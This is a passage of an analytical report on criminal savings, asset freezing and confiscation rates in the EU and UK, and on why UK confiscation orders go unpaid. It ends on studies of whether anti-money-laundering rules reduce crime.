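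These findings make it unlikely that organised criminals spend everything, but they can't be used to calculate a savings rate. Each case covers a whole network, so its five assets may belong to several people. The researchers also chose cases with detailed information, counted items without totalling their value, and left out cash and bank deposits.

### Two estimates of what is left

UNODC estimated that $53 billion of the $84 billion in gross profits from cocaine in 2009, or 63%, was available for laundering. Gross profits were what users paid minus about $1 billion in production costs. The calculation used estimates of the number of traffickers and the structure of the market, which UNODC inferred from individual drug seizures. The share available for laundering was 92% of gross profits at the wholesale level and 46% at the retail level.

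The gap between 92% and 46% fits the other evidence, because a few wholesalers share large profits while many retailers earn small ones. But UNODC warned that its cocaine results rely on many untested assumptions, including the number of traffickers. Its figures for all crime imply a higher share, 76%, which rests largely on FATF's old 70% assumption.

Money available for laundering is not necessarily money that offenders will keep. A trafficker can launder €50,000 and then spend it on a holiday. Stephen Prichard tried to estimate what offenders keep, using a model in the UK government's *Organised crime* (2007), a Home Office publication that he edited with Richard Dubourg. He worked in four steps:

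1. He took the revenue of organised crime in the UK, about £11.4 billion a year in 2003 prices. It came from drugs, fraud, smuggled tobacco and alcohol, counterfeit goods, and the smuggling and trafficking of people.
2. He divided this revenue between retailers, middlemen and producers in Britain and suppliers abroad.
3. He subtracted the costs of running a criminal business, which he put at about 20% of revenue. For drugs, these were mainly wages, lost shipments, laundering fees and packaging.
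4. He assumed that offenders stored between 10% and 50% of the remaining profit in assets, depending on their income.

For the fourth step, Prichard had no reliable data on offenders, so he started from a government survey of ordinary households:

| Assumed income of the offender | Share of profit stored in assets | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Under £15,000, or a heavy spender such as a street drug dealer | 10% | Lowest-spending tenth of households |
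| £15,000 to £50,000 | 20% | Average household |
| £50,000 to £250,000 | 30% | Highest-spending 1% of households |
| Over £250,000 | 50% | Prichard's judgement |

The result was £2.0 billion a year in new assets that British authorities could in theory seize. Another £3.3 billion of revenue went abroad. Prichard's assumptions also imply how much went on costs and personal spending:

| Use of the revenue | Amount | Share of £11.4bn |
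|---|---|---|
| Sent abroad | £3.3bn | 29% |
| Running costs | £1.6bn | 14% |
| Personal spending | £4.4bn | 39% |
| New assets in the UK | £2.0bn | 18% |

(Amounts are rounded.)

On Prichard's assumptions, retail drug dealers stored a much smaller share of their income in assets than middlemen in the drug trade did. Retail dealers received about £2.2 billion and stored £180 million of it, while middlemen received about £1.5 billion and stored £580 million.

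The total depends most on the 50% savings rate, which has the least evidence behind it. This rate applies to drug importers, wholesalers and producers and to the better-paid fraudsters, who together account for more than 60% of the £2.0 billion. If they saved 30%, like the richest households in the survey, the total would fall to about £1.5 billion. Prichard calculated that halving the rates at the bottom would remove only about £200 million. His definition of saving is also broad and includes buying a car, extending a house and paying into a pension.

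Prichard made one rough check of his method by comparing his results with courts' confiscation orders. Fraud other than smuggling brought in 16% of the revenue in his model but 30% of the seizable assets, because he assumed that fraudsters saved more and sent less abroad. It made up 45% of the value of the confiscation orders. Allowing for savings brought the model closer to the courts' figure, but the remaining gap could mean that the estimate of fraud was too low.

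UNODC's 63% and Prichard's 18% differ so much mainly because Prichard removed personal spending and money sent abroad. Neither figure is a measurement. Prichard's is more relevant to what British authorities could seize, though it omits any savings offenders hold abroad.

### Money that goes back into crime

If a third of British criminal profits goes back into crime, as in the research Taylor cites, offenders have £14.6 billion of the £21.9 billion left to spend on themselves or save. British recoveries in 2025/26 were 2.4% of that smaller amount, compared with 1.6% of the full £21.9 billion.

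That adjustment probably makes the agencies look more effective than they are, because some reinvested money can still be seized. When a dealer pays a wholesaler for the next kilo, the wholesaler is more likely than the dealer to save the money. The authorities then have a chance to seize it from the wholesaler, although he may be in a different country. Wages are harder to recover because they split a large profit among drivers and lookouts, in amounts small enough for them to spend.

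Offenders also reinvest some of their income in property that a court can confiscate. Levi and Soudijn report that offenders used about half of the companies in the Dutch files to support drug smuggling and similar crimes. A fruit importer, for example, can order a container from South America with cocaine hidden inside. Buying such a company puts money back into crime, but a court can still confiscate the company.

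### What spending does to the interception rate

The effect of spending on the rate is a simple division:

share taken of what remains = share taken of earnings ÷ share of earnings that remains

This is why 1% of earnings was 2% of savings in the invented country described at the start, where offenders spent half of their income. The estimates above give a range of results for the same 1%:

| Share of earnings that remains | Basis | Share taken of what remains |
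|---|---|---|
| 76% | UNODC, all crime | 1.3% |
| 63% | UNODC, cocaine | 1.6% |
| 50% | Illustration | 2.0% |
| 18% | Prichard, organised crime in the UK | 5.6% |

Spending therefore cannot explain a low interception rate on its own. If authorities seize 1% of criminal income, that is half of what remains only if offenders have spent 98%. Even on Prichard's figures, which imply the least money left to seize, authorities miss more than nine-tenths of that money.

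British recoveries at the time were close to this example. Agencies recovered £125 million in 2006/07, which was about 1.1% of the revenue in Prichard's model and 6% of the new assets (he wrote "just over five per cent"). The 6% is too high, because the £125 million came from all kinds of offenders, while the assets in the model belonged only to organised criminals.

Comparing the amount taken from offenders with one year's savings also makes the authorities look more successful than they are, because they can also look for any savings left from earlier years. If offenders added £2.0 billion to their assets every year, lost £125 million of it and spent none of the rest, they would hold about £19 billion after ten years, and the yearly £125 million would be less than 1% of that. Offenders do spend some of the money, but Prichard too thought the accumulated total was likely to be far larger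 than one year's addition.

Measuring collections as a share of savings can also make the authorities look more effective when they aren't. Prichard points out that the threat of confiscation may itself encourage offenders to spend now. If this led the offenders in the invented country to save 40 instead of 50, the 1 that the state collects would be 2.5% of savings instead of 2%. The state would have collected no more money, and offenders would have enjoyed more of theirs.

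### Ordering offenders to repay what they have spent

Spending the money does not cancel the debt. In an example from a UK government policy paper, a fraudster who gains £100,000 must pay back £100,000. The court can also count all the revenue from a crime without subtracting expenses, so a drug dealer may owe money that went on stock and wages. In the Netherlands, the way law and practice define criminal profit was an important reason why 102 convicted offenders paid less than prosecutors had claimed, according to *Explaining attrition*, the Dutch legal website Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's summary of the research.

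Offenders can pay such an order from lawful assets, so it works well against a fraudster who has spent the £100,000 but inherited a house. If the fraudster has only £30,000 left, no one can collect more than that. Prichard notes that most offenders do not have enough to repay everything, so the size of an order normally depends on their assets rather than their gain from crime.

Some confiscation orders demand far more than offenders can pay. The authorities collected £150.9 million under these orders in 2025/26, according to the Home Office. In late 2025, Spotlight on Corruption reported that offenders still owed £2.8 billion and that the authorities thought they could recover £207 million of it.

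## What authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom freeze and recover

British authorities recovered £345.3 million in 2025/26, less than half of it through confiscation orders, and the Home Office publishes a full breakdown of the rest. The EU has no comparable accounts. Its institutions usually quote a rate of "about 2%", but they disagree on whether that is the share of criminal money that authorities seize or the share they finally confiscate.

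### Where the EU's 2% comes from

Europol's 2016 survey put frozen assets at 2.2% of criminal proceeds and confiscated assets at 1.1%, and these remained the official estimates for years. The European Commission repeated both rates in a 2020 report, according to *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020). The Commission found that 24 of the 26 countries bound by the existing directive had raised their laws to its standards, but it did not find the recovery figures convincing. In 2022 the Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, still wrote in *Impact assessment / Fighting organised crime* that authorities froze 2% and confiscated 1% "today", although the data behind those rates were by then at least eight years old.

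By then the European Commission was using the higher estimate of criminal income, €139 billion a year, as in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022). Dividing Europol's old amounts by that figure would have lowered the rates to 1.7% and 0.9%.

Paulic's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* quotes a new calculation that Europol made in 2023. Europol compared seizures with the full range behind the €139 billion estimate of criminal revenue. Seizures were 4.4% of the low end, €92 billion, and 2.2% of the high end, €188 billion. Both percentages imply seizures of about €4.1 billion. Europol considered even €188 billion "undoubtedly an underestimation", so it concluded that the share was below 2%.

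The €4.1 billion seized is 3% of the €139 billion a year that the Commission estimates criminals make. It would be less than 2% only if criminals made more than €205 billion a year. That is quite possible, since the estimate covers only nine markets, but the "below 2%" figure then depends on a judgement about how much crime the estimate missed.

Other officials soon repeated the figure as though it referred to confiscation. Eurojust's *Economic crime*, a page from the agency that helps EU prosecutors work together, puts the assets "confiscated" below 2%. Europol's own threat assessment, *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), puts confiscation at "approximately 2%" without giving data for it. Agence Europe's *Cross-border recovery of criminal assets* reports that a Belgian government paper presented in December 2025 put the share recovered at less than 2%.

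In January 2026 Cyprus, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, prepared a working paper for a meeting of justice ministers. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports that the paper gave both a confiscation rate below 2% and a figure of at least €139 billion for criminal income. The Latvian Ministry of Justice (2026) combined the two numbers in its account of the meeting, writing that authorities confiscate around 2% of the €139 billion. That would be about €2.8 billion a year.

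Authorities seized €4.1 billion, but that figure does not show how much courts confiscated. If courts confirmed about half of the seizures, as Europol's 2016 survey suggested, they confiscated roughly €2 billion, or 1.5% of €139 billion. "Below 2%" may therefore also be true of confiscation, but Europol's 2023 calculation did not establish it.

The increase from €2.4 billion frozen in the first survey to €4.1 billion seized in the second also does not show that authorities are doing better. In the first survey, the country with the highest value reported at least €4.4 billion in every year from 2010 to 2014. The second survey's total for the whole EU is smaller than that, so it must rest on different definitions or returns, unless that country's seizures fell sharply.

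### What EU countries now have to count

Directive 2024/1260, the EU's new law on asset recovery and confiscation, should eventually produce better figures. Countries had until 23 November 2026 to put it into national law. According to the European Parliament's *Revision of the directive on the freezing and confiscation of proceeds*, it does not apply to Denmark.

Under Article 28, each EU member state must send the Commission eleven statistics every year. They include the number of freezing and confiscation orders carried out, the estimated value of property when it was frozen, and the estimated value of property recovered at the time of confiscation. Countries must also report their requests to other member states, the value of property recovered through them, and the value of property set aside for social use. These reports would remove one weakness of Europol's first survey, in which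 only 15 offices could give any figure for confiscated assets.

Countries have to supply three of the eleven statistics only "where available at central level". One of these is the value of confiscated property compared with its value when it was frozen. This is the most useful statistic for measuring how much authorities lose between freezing and confiscation, but countries whose courts do not report to a central body can leave it out. Countries also don't have to report which crimes the property came from or whether a bank's report started the case. The list contains no estimate of criminal proceeds, so analysts will still need another source for the denominator of the interception rate.

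The first complete figures may arrive too late for the Commission's first review. Countries must send each year's statistics by 31 December of the following year. A country that began counting at the directive's deadline would have its first full year of data in 2027 and could send it as late as 31 December 2028. The Commission must report on the directive's implementation five weeks earlier, by 24 November 2028. A fuller evaluation is due in November 2031, when the Commission should have three complete years of figures.

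Estimates of the freezing rate will depend heavily on whether countries report the value of the property they actually froze or the value of their freezing orders. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, publishes both. In 2025 it obtained orders for €1.13 billion, the sum that defendants might have to repay, but froze assets worth €288.93 million, according to its *Seizures and confiscation of criminal assets*. The first figure would give a freezing rate about four times as high as the second. Article 28 calls for the value of the property, which should mean the second figure.

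### British recoveries in 2025/26

The Home Office divides its total for England, Wales and Northern Ireland by the power that authorities used:

| How the authorities recovered the money | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confiscation orders after a conviction | £158.0m | £150.9m |
| Civil forfeiture of money in bank accounts | £65.0m | £100.4m |
| Civil forfeiture of cash | £52.9m | £52.0m |
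| Civil forfeiture of listed valuables | £4.2m | £3.4m |
| Civil recovery orders in the High Court | £7.5m | £38.5m |
| Total | £287.8m | £345.3m |

(The parts do not add up exactly, because of rounding and because some forfeiture records do not give the type of property.)

The total was 57% higher than in 2020/21, or 29% after inflation, but 2020/21 was a low starting point. Pandemic restrictions had slowed investigations and trials, and payments under confiscation orders were the lowest of the six years. The *Asset recovery statistical bulletin* (2024), an earlier Home Office release, found that recoveries fell by 15% after inflation between 2018/19 and 2023/24.

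Authorities recovered more in 2021/22 than in 2025/26. Forfeitures brought in £194.8 million in 2021/22, and the Home Office's six-year total and median imply that confiscation orders added about £153 million. Together, these make at least £348 million before any civil recovery.

Bank accounts have replaced cash as the main source of forfeited money. Cash forfeitures were worth more in 2020/21, but accounts have brought in more in most years since, and almost twice as much in 2025/26. Authorities still take cash more often, with 3,239 cash forfeitures averaging £16,000 and 1,497 account forfeitures averaging £67,000.

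Account forfeitures rose from £65.0 million to £100.4 million. Forfeitures of £1 million or more accounted for £19.4 million of the increase, rising from £13.9 million to £33.3 million, although the published counts imply that there were only eight of them, up from five. The other £16 million came from 371 additional forfeitures under £1 million. The average forfeiture in this group stayed at about £45,000.

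The shift could mean that banks' checks and reports now contribute more to recoveries, but the forfeiture totals don't show what led investigators to an account.

Authorities seem to have more trouble keeping money they freeze in accounts than cash they seize. In 2025/26 they froze £277.1 million in accounts and forfeited £100.4 million, equal to 36% of the amount frozen. They forfeited £52.0 million in cash, equal to 62% of the £83.6 million the Home Office records as seized. The amounts do not come from the same cases, since a freeze in one year often leads to a forfeiture in another. Still, the difference makes sense because a company can produce invoices to explain a payment, while few people have paperwork for large amounts of cash.

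### How a few large cases change the totals

British recoveries rose by £57.5 million in 2025/26. More than half of the rise, £31.0 million, came from civil recovery orders, which depend on a small number of High Court cases. Confiscation and forfeiture cases below £1 million contributed £19.3 million. Recoveries from these smaller cases rose by about 9%, compared with 20% for all recoveries. The 9% is probably a better measure of how much more the authorities are doing.

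Large cases can reverse the trend in recoveries. In 2022/23 the Serious Fraud Office collected £93.5 million in one confiscation case, and the NCA won the £53.9 million from suspended Barclays accounts described earlier. Together these made up 43% of the year's recoveries of about £343 million. Recoveries fell by 29% in 2023/24, to £243.3 million, but without those two cases they would have risen by about a quarter.

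The £1.1 billion that authorities froze in 2025/26 is even more sensitive to large orders. Restraint orders account for £677.0 million of it, and 84 of these orders account for £484.0 million. The Home Office values the largest at £30 million and says that several agencies obtained orders of exactly this value. £30 million is probably the midpoint of one of the bands into which officials sort restraint orders. If so, the true values could be well above or below it.

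Later revisions can be even larger. The Home Office's 2024 bulletin put the largest restraint order in six years at £350 million, although the period included 2021/22, the year of the £1 billion order mentioned earlier. Officials must have added that order or changed its value afterwards.

### British interception rates

The table divides British recoveries and frozen assets by the three British estimates of criminal money discussed earlier.

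| Amount | Share of £21.9bn | Share of £100bn | Share of £325bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered in 2023/24: £243.3m | 1.1% | 0.24% | 0.07% |
| Recovered in 2025/26: £345.3m | 1.6% | 0.35% | 0.1% |
| Frozen in 2025/26: £1,053m | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The 1.1% rate is the best matched of these because both its numbers are for 2023/24. The 1.6% rate compares recoveries with an estimate of criminal income two years earlier, so it is too high if that income has since grown. If it grew 5% a year, from £21.9 billion to £24.1 billion, the rate would be 1.4%. Even the 1.1% rate is only loosely matched, because much of the money that authorities collected in 2023/24 came from older crimes.

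The gap between 4.8% frozen and 1.6% recovered is normal for Britain. Over the six years to March 2026, authorities seized or froze £1.7 billion under their forfeiture powers and forfeited £794.4 million, just under half. They restrained another £3.5 billion in criminal cases, leaving out the £1 billion order, and collected £868.3 million under confiscation orders. Total recoveries were about a third of the total seized, frozen or restrained. The share of those assets that authorities recovered must be lower, because some offenders pay confiscation orders from assets that were never restrained.

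The recoveries and the estimates also cover different territory. The recovery statistics include Northern Ireland but not Scotland, while the £21.9 billion excludes Northern Ireland and the other two estimates cover the whole United Kingdom. Foreign crime probably distorts the rates more than either of these differences. The National Crime Agency's *SOC Finance* (2026) describes Britain as an attractive place to launder money from crimes committed at home and overseas. Any money from overseas crimes that British authorities recover adds to their total, but the £21.9 billion excludes such money.

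The official frozen total excludes £614.4 million that authorities froze under High Court orders in 2025/26. Including it would raise the rate from 4.8% to 7.6%. But much of that money is suspected to come from foreign corruption, so we could learn little about crime in England and Wales from the higher rate.

British records are not detailed enough to calculate separate rates for each kind of crime, which would be more informative. Officials attribute 58% of the money seized or frozen under forfeiture powers to money laundering, but the Home Office warns that agencies often use this label as a catch-all, so it can include money from drugs and fraud.

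The rate's numerator and denominator can be matched more closely for cash. The National Crime Agency estimates that there is £12 billion or more in criminal cash each year. Authorities seized at most 0.7% of that amount in 2025/26 and forfeited 0.4%. The true share is somewhat higher, since offenders may also hand over cash to pay confiscation orders.

The rates based on £100 billion and £325 billion are the least reliable. The National Crime Agency's *Money laundering and illicit finance* says that there are no exact figures but that the total could be "hundreds of billions" a year. If it were £200 billion, recoveries in 2025/26 would be 0.17% of the total. The Joffe Trust's *Measuring the Scale of UK Money Laundering* (2026), which summarises a discussion among experts, calls the NCA's figure too broad. The £325 billion figure is a sum of separate totals, and the Joffe Trust paper, drawing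 on a 2019 article by Matthew Collin, says that no existing method produces totals that can be cleanly added together.

### What the official figures leave out

The Home Office total leaves out some of the money that criminals lose, including tax. If HM Revenue and Customs taxes a drug dealer's unexplained income, the dealer loses money just as surely as if a court had confiscated it, but the tax authority publishes these collections separately.

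A complete interception rate would include stolen money that a bank finds in a fraudster's account and returns to the victim, because the fraudster loses it. But banks also refund victims from their own funds, which leaves the fraudster with the stolen money, so adding all refunds to recoveries would exaggerate what criminals lose. The £26.1 million in compensation that victims received through confiscation orders in 2025/26 is already part of the £150.9 million, so adding it again would count it twice.

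When a bank blocks a payment before it leaves the victim's account, the money never becomes criminal proceeds, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the interception rate.

Banks can also stop money that is already criminal. A firm that suspects a transaction can ask the NCA for a "defence against money laundering", which protects the firm from prosecution if it goes ahead. If the NCA refuses, the firm normally holds the money while investigators decide whether to freeze it. According to Plenitude Consulting's *NCA publishes National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime 2024* (2024), such requests denied criminals £270 million in 2022/23, nearly half the £570.0 million that the Home Office first reported as frozen that year. The two figures may overlap, since investigators can follow a refusal with an account freezing order.

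Fines are probably the largest omission with an available figure. Spotlight on Corruption's *Closing the UK economic crime enforcement gap* (2023) calculates that agencies raised £3.9 billion between 2016 and 2021, or £748 million a year, through fines and all forms of asset recovery. Recoveries were £235.6 million in 2018/19, so if that year was typical, fines raised about £500 million a year. A fine may remove some of a company's profit from paying bribes, but fining a bank for poor customer checks takes nothing from the criminals who used it.

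Adding £500 million in fines and £270 million in refused transactions to the recoveries of 2025/26 would give about £1.1 billion, or 5% of £21.9 billion. This total is generous because it counts every fine as criminal money and combines amounts from different years, but it leaves out tax and the stolen payments that banks sent back.

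## Why confiscation orders often go unpaid

Courts in England, Wales and Northern Ireland ordered offenders to pay £367.3 million in 2025/26, the most in the Home Office's six-year series. The authorities collected £150.9 million that year, some of it under older orders. According to HM Courts & Tribunals Service's *Trust Statement 2025-26* (2026), offenders owed £3.19 billion on 31 March 2026, £311 million more than a year earlier, and officials expected to recover £253 million, or 8%, of the total.

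If offenders have hidden most of the other £2.94 billion, Britain's low interception rate is partly a failure to collect it. But better enforcement would bring in very little if offenders don't have the money.

### How a court sets the amount

A confiscation order requires the offender to pay the state a sum of money. It does not give the state a particular house or car, although the court can appoint a receiver to sell what the offender owns.

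The court first values the offender's benefit from crime. For some offenders, this is the gain from the crimes they were convicted of. Others have what the law calls a criminal lifestyle, because they committed certain offences, such as drug trafficking, or several offences for gain. The court can then add their assets and spending over the previous six years, unless they prove that the money was lawful.

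The court then works out how much is available to pay. It adds up the offender's property, "tainted" gifts (broadly, those made after the offending began) and anything it believes the offender has hidden. The order is for the benefit or the available amount, whichever is lower. But the offender must show that less than the full benefit is available, and cannot do so if absent. The National Audit Office's *Confiscation orders* (2013) describes a VAT fraudster who absconded on bail, after which the court set the order at the full benefit of £28.6 million.

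After the payment deadline, the debt accrues interest at 8% a year. When the court makes the order, it also sets a prison term for failing to pay, but serving the term neither reduces the debt nor stops the interest. Only a court can cancel the debt, in rare circumstances such as the offender's death.

### An order that can never be paid

Suppose a court convicts a drug dealer who made £100,000 from the sales that prosecutors can prove. The dealer handled another £400,000 over six years and cannot show a lawful source for it, so the court puts the benefit at £500,000. Investigators find assets worth £80,000. The court accepts that the dealer has spent £220,000 of the rest and decides that the remaining £200,000 is hidden.

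| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Benefit from crime | £500,000 |
| Known assets | £80,000 |
| Assets the court believes are hidden | £200,000 |
| Confiscation order | £280,000 |
| Paid on time, from the known assets | £80,000 |
| Still unpaid | £200,000 |
| Interest over the next ten years | £160,000 |
| Debt after ten years | £360,000 |

(The table uses simple interest. This fits the national accounts for 2025-26, in which the interest added was about 7% of the unpaid principal but less than 4% of the whole debt.)

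After ten years the dealer owes more than the court originally ordered, even though the state has collected £80,000. The accounts don't show whether the dealer kept the £200,000 or had spent it too. Enforcement has failed if the dealer kept it, but otherwise the state has already taken everything the dealer owned. If the court had treated the whole missing £420,000 as hidden, the dealer would owe £756,000 after ten years.

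### What makes up the £3.19 billion

Interest accounts for £1.46 billion of the debt, or 46%. It builds up on every overdue order, whether or not the court thought the offender had hidden anything. Another 15% is unpaid principal that officials attribute to hidden assets, and 5% is owed by people who have died, been deported or disappeared. The remaining 34% includes some other orders that officials expect to be difficult to collect, for example because the offender gave assets away.

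In 2025-26, HM Courts & Tribunals Service added £116 million in interest to unpaid confiscation orders and recorded £143 million in collections. Even if courts had made no new orders that year, the debt would have fallen by only £27 million. About 20,000 of the 33,347 open cases owe only interest.

Most of the debt is also old:

| Age of the debt | Owed | Officials expect to recover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
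| Up to 1 year | £290m | £122m | 42% |
| 1 to 2 years | £70m | £19m | 27% |
| 2 to 5 years | £224m | £66m | 29% |
| Over 5 years | £2,609m | £46m | 2% |

These figures are accounting estimates. Enforcement agencies assess the largest orders one by one and use past payments to predict how much the rest will bring in. Raising the forecast of collections by a quarter would add only £14 million to the total.

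The authorities collect a much larger share of new orders than the total debt suggests. By the end of March they had collected 28% of the value of orders made during the year, and some offenders still had time to pay. Two exceptional orders, one of them under appeal, made up £154 million of the amount imposed. If offenders had paid nothing on those two, the authorities had collected about half of the rest.

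Large orders are the main problem. According to the Home Office, debts of more than £1 million make up 71% of what offenders owe, but cases of that size brought in only £26.0 million of the £150.9 million collected.

### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, had found the same pattern in 2013. Since 1987 the authorities had collected 89% of the value of orders for £1,000 or less, counting interest, but only 18% for orders above £1 million. Despite the high collection rate, the small orders recovered little of the money made from crime. Courts had found that the offenders given these 23,400 small orders had gained £1.7 billion from crime, but had ordered them to pay only £6.5 million.

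The review became known for its estimate that the state confiscated 26p of every £100 of criminal proceeds in 2012-13. The auditors divided the £133 million collected by £52 billion, an estimate of fraud's cost to the British economy that they used in place of total criminal proceeds. The result is rough. Leaving out drugs and other crime makes the rate too high. Two other problems make it too low: the £52 billion covered the whole United Kingdom, while the orders came from England and Wales, and a victim's loss can exceed the criminal's gain. Including forfeiture and other kinds of recovery would raise the figure to 35p.

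The auditors' figures for the orders themselves are more useful:

| | 2012-13 | Since 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit found by the courts | £1.6bn | £15.8bn |
| Amount ordered | £318m | £2.1bn |
| Amount collected | £133m | £1.0bn |

In 2012-13, courts judged that only a fifth of what offenders had gained from crime was still available, so they left most of the money out of confiscation orders before anyone tried to collect it. In nearly 7,000 cases, courts had ordered offenders to pay less than £5, although their gains totalled £1 billion. Agencies could have checked later whether those offenders had new assets, but seldom did.

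Prison did little to make the remaining debtors pay. Only 2% paid in full after courts activated their default sentences in 2012. *In the Media*, a press page of the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, cites a parliamentary finding that people who had served or were serving such sentences owed £490 million. Confiscation cost about £102 million a year, including £18.5 million to keep defaulters in prison.

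The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, blamed late freezing of assets, which gave major criminals time to put them in their spouses' names or move them overseas (summary, UK Parliament website). The government accepted all six of the committee's recommendations. In *Confiscation orders* (2016), the National Audit Office judged that the government had fully carried out only one, through a 2015 law that lengthened prison terms for not paying and let judges ban offenders from travelling. Collections had risen to £155 million. But compared with two years before, agencies were using 12% fewer restraint orders, which freeze assets, and had 6% fewer investigators qualified to use the full powers.

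The debt has doubled since September 2015, when it was £1.61 billion, while the amount that officials expect to collect has risen by only £50 million. Interest accounts for more than 60% of the increase in the debt.

### What changed in 2026

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* rewrote much of the confiscation law for England and Wales, and most of the changes took effect on 29 June 2026. They apply to all hearings and orders from that day, with a few exceptions for older crimes (Skudra, 2026, *Change to the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*).

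The Act now sets out the hidden-assets rule, which judges had developed through case law. A court must value the property it thinks the offender has hidden, and must consider whether spending or falling prices could explain the gap. In the invented case, the judge would have to consider how much the dealer had spent before deciding that £200,000 was hidden. This could produce more realistic orders, but judges still have a lot of discretion. The government's *Circular 006/2026* (2026) says courts may treat "any unexplained difference" between benefit and known assets as hidden property.

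Several other changes should reduce unrealistic orders. A court can lower the benefit, even to zero, for someone who held money only briefly, such as someone a gang persuaded to lend it a bank account. Courts now consider whether an offender has a criminal lifestyle only when prosecutors ask, and must give weight to an offender's reasons for having no evidence. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a barrister's guide to the changes (Beynon, 2026), also describes a new procedure for lowering an order when property sells for less than the court had assumed. However, the Act also makes it easier for courts to find a criminal lifestyle, because one of the tests now requires convictions for two other offences instead of three.

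The provisions that deal most directly with unpaid orders were not yet in force in July 2026. If a court expects an offender not to pay, one provision would require it to draft its enforcement orders in advance. Another would let the Crown Court enforce orders itself, with prison terms of up to 14 years for failing to pay debts above £1 million.

The Act also provides for provisional discharge. Two years after making an order, a court could treat it as satisfied if further enforcement seemed pointless, taking into account how much of the debt was interest. The court could revive the order if assets turned up. Provisional discharge would let staff concentrate on debts they can collect. It would also cut the official debt and raise the share that looks recoverable, without bringing in any money. A fall in the debt after this power takes effect will therefore not be good evidence of better enforcement.

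### Whether the missing money exists

Jabbar (2026), a lawyer writing in the Law Gazette, argues from experience that the gap between orders and payments is not simply an enforcement problem. Earlier reviews cited by the National Audit Office support this view. They found that investigators and prosecutors had overestimated offenders' assets, partly because government targets rewarded large orders. The auditors thought the quality of evidence had since improved, but courts were still cutting some orders heavily on appeal. For example, two VAT fraudsters had orders of £92.3 million each, which were reduced to a combined £16.1 million.

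In other cases it is easier to believe that the offender has the money. A judge found that a man convicted of a precious-metals fraud in 2008 had benefited by more than £1 billion. He had moved money through several trust funds, and his wife claimed some of the assets. The court ordered him to pay £20 million, much of which it thought was overseas. By September 2013 he had paid £200,000 and was serving seven years for default. If he had the other £19.8 million, he was in effect keeping £2.8 million for each year of his sentence, and might well have preferred prison to paying.

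After courts activated their default sentences, 2% of people paid, but some of the other 98% may also have had money. The 2% figure also leaves out people who paid earlier because they feared prison. Still, among people who go to prison instead of paying, someone who owes £50,000 is more likely to be unable to pay than someone who owes £20 million.

Interest makes up almost half of the total debt, more than hidden assets do, and it doesn't represent property that offenders have hidden. Officials attribute about £480 million of the unpaid principal to hidden assets, though offenders may have already spent some of that money. The National Audit Office reported in 2016 that officials thought offenders with confiscation orders held £300 million overseas, less than a fifth of the debt at the time. Even without the interest, most of the debt looks unlikely to be recovered, because officials expect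 to collect an amount equal to only 15% of the unpaid principal.

Foreign figures help little in choosing between the two explanations. When the European Commission asked the EU's 27 member states in 2007 how much they had confiscated, only three gave an amount. Europol found that about half of frozen assets are eventually confiscated, and the British authorities had collected 48% of the value of orders by 2013, excluding interest. These similar figures measure different things, because assets drop out of Europol's figures before the final decision, whereas British offenders fail to pay after it. The Dutch study mentioned earlier is a closer comparison, and it supports the view that the law itself inflates orders.

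British forfeiture avoids most of this problem because it takes money that the authorities have already seized or frozen. The Home Office uses the amount of the forfeiture order as the amount received.

If the authorities collected the whole £253 million in one year, on top of their usual recoveries, the British interception rate for that year would rise from 1.6% to 2.7% of £21.9 billion. If the money to pay all the outstanding principal existed and they collected that too, the rate would reach 9.5%, but this would compare debts built up over decades with the proceeds of one year's crime.

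## What studies find about whether the rules reduce crime or move it

Offenders would keep most of their money even if every confiscation order were collected in full, so if AML rules reduce crime much, they must do it mainly by means other than confiscation. Economists have looked for an effect on crime by comparing places where the rules became stricter with places where they did not.

These studies measure three outcomes that people often confuse: how much dirty money banks handle, how much is laundered in total, and how much crime is committed. Suppose the offenders in a region earn 100 a year from crime, put 40 of it into banks and launder another 10 through shops and property. A new rule then makes the banks turn away 15. If offenders take the 15 to the shops, the banks handle less dirty money, but total laundering is still 50. If they spend the 15 as cash, laundering falls to 35, but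 they still earn 100. Crime falls only if the extra trouble persuades some of them to commit fewer offences. A bank regulator would see the same drop in dirty deposits in the first two cases and might report it as a success against crime.

### Strict countries and lenient countries

Ferwerda followed up the laundering model described earlier with a test on 17 developed countries, most of them European. Two researchers read each country's official evaluation and scored the country from 0 to 5 on each of FATF's 40 recommendations. Ferwerda then compared the scores with the crime police had recorded, allowing for differences in income.

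Countries that cooperated more with foreign authorities, for example on extradition, had significantly less crime. Laws against laundering, the public bodies that enforce them, and the duties on banks and other businesses had no clear link with crime.

The estimated effect of cooperation is implausibly large. Each extra point on the 40-point cooperation score was associated with 518 fewer recorded crimes, presumably per 100,000 residents. Police in western Europe typically record several thousand crimes per 100,000 residents, so a ten-point improvement would eliminate roughly half of all crime, including burglaries and assaults that have little to do with laundering. The estimate probably reflects some other difference between the countries that is correlated with cooperation.

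A 2015 study by Alberto Chong and Florencio López-de-Silanes looked at laundering instead of crime. It found less laundering in countries with stricter rules, according to *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025). Any such comparison has to use estimates of laundering, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

Strict countries also differ from lenient ones in other ways, which can bias comparisons between them. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's wealth and size were the main predictors of how well it complied with FATF's standards, probably because compliance requires a large investment that small or poor countries struggle to afford. Rich countries can also pay for better police and courts, so they may have both strict rules and less crime even if the rules do nothing. Comparisons can also make the rules look less effective than they are, because a country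 with a serious mafia problem has more reason to pass tough laws.

### Countries that FATF evaluated at different times

Fracassi and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between countries that had just gone through a FATF evaluation and countries that had not. Countries make more than 85% of their improvements in the three years after the evaluation report, when FATF is checking on their progress. FATF evaluates each country about once every ten years, in an order that it sets at the start of each round. The order depends mainly on when each country was last evaluated, so it should have little to do with current crime.

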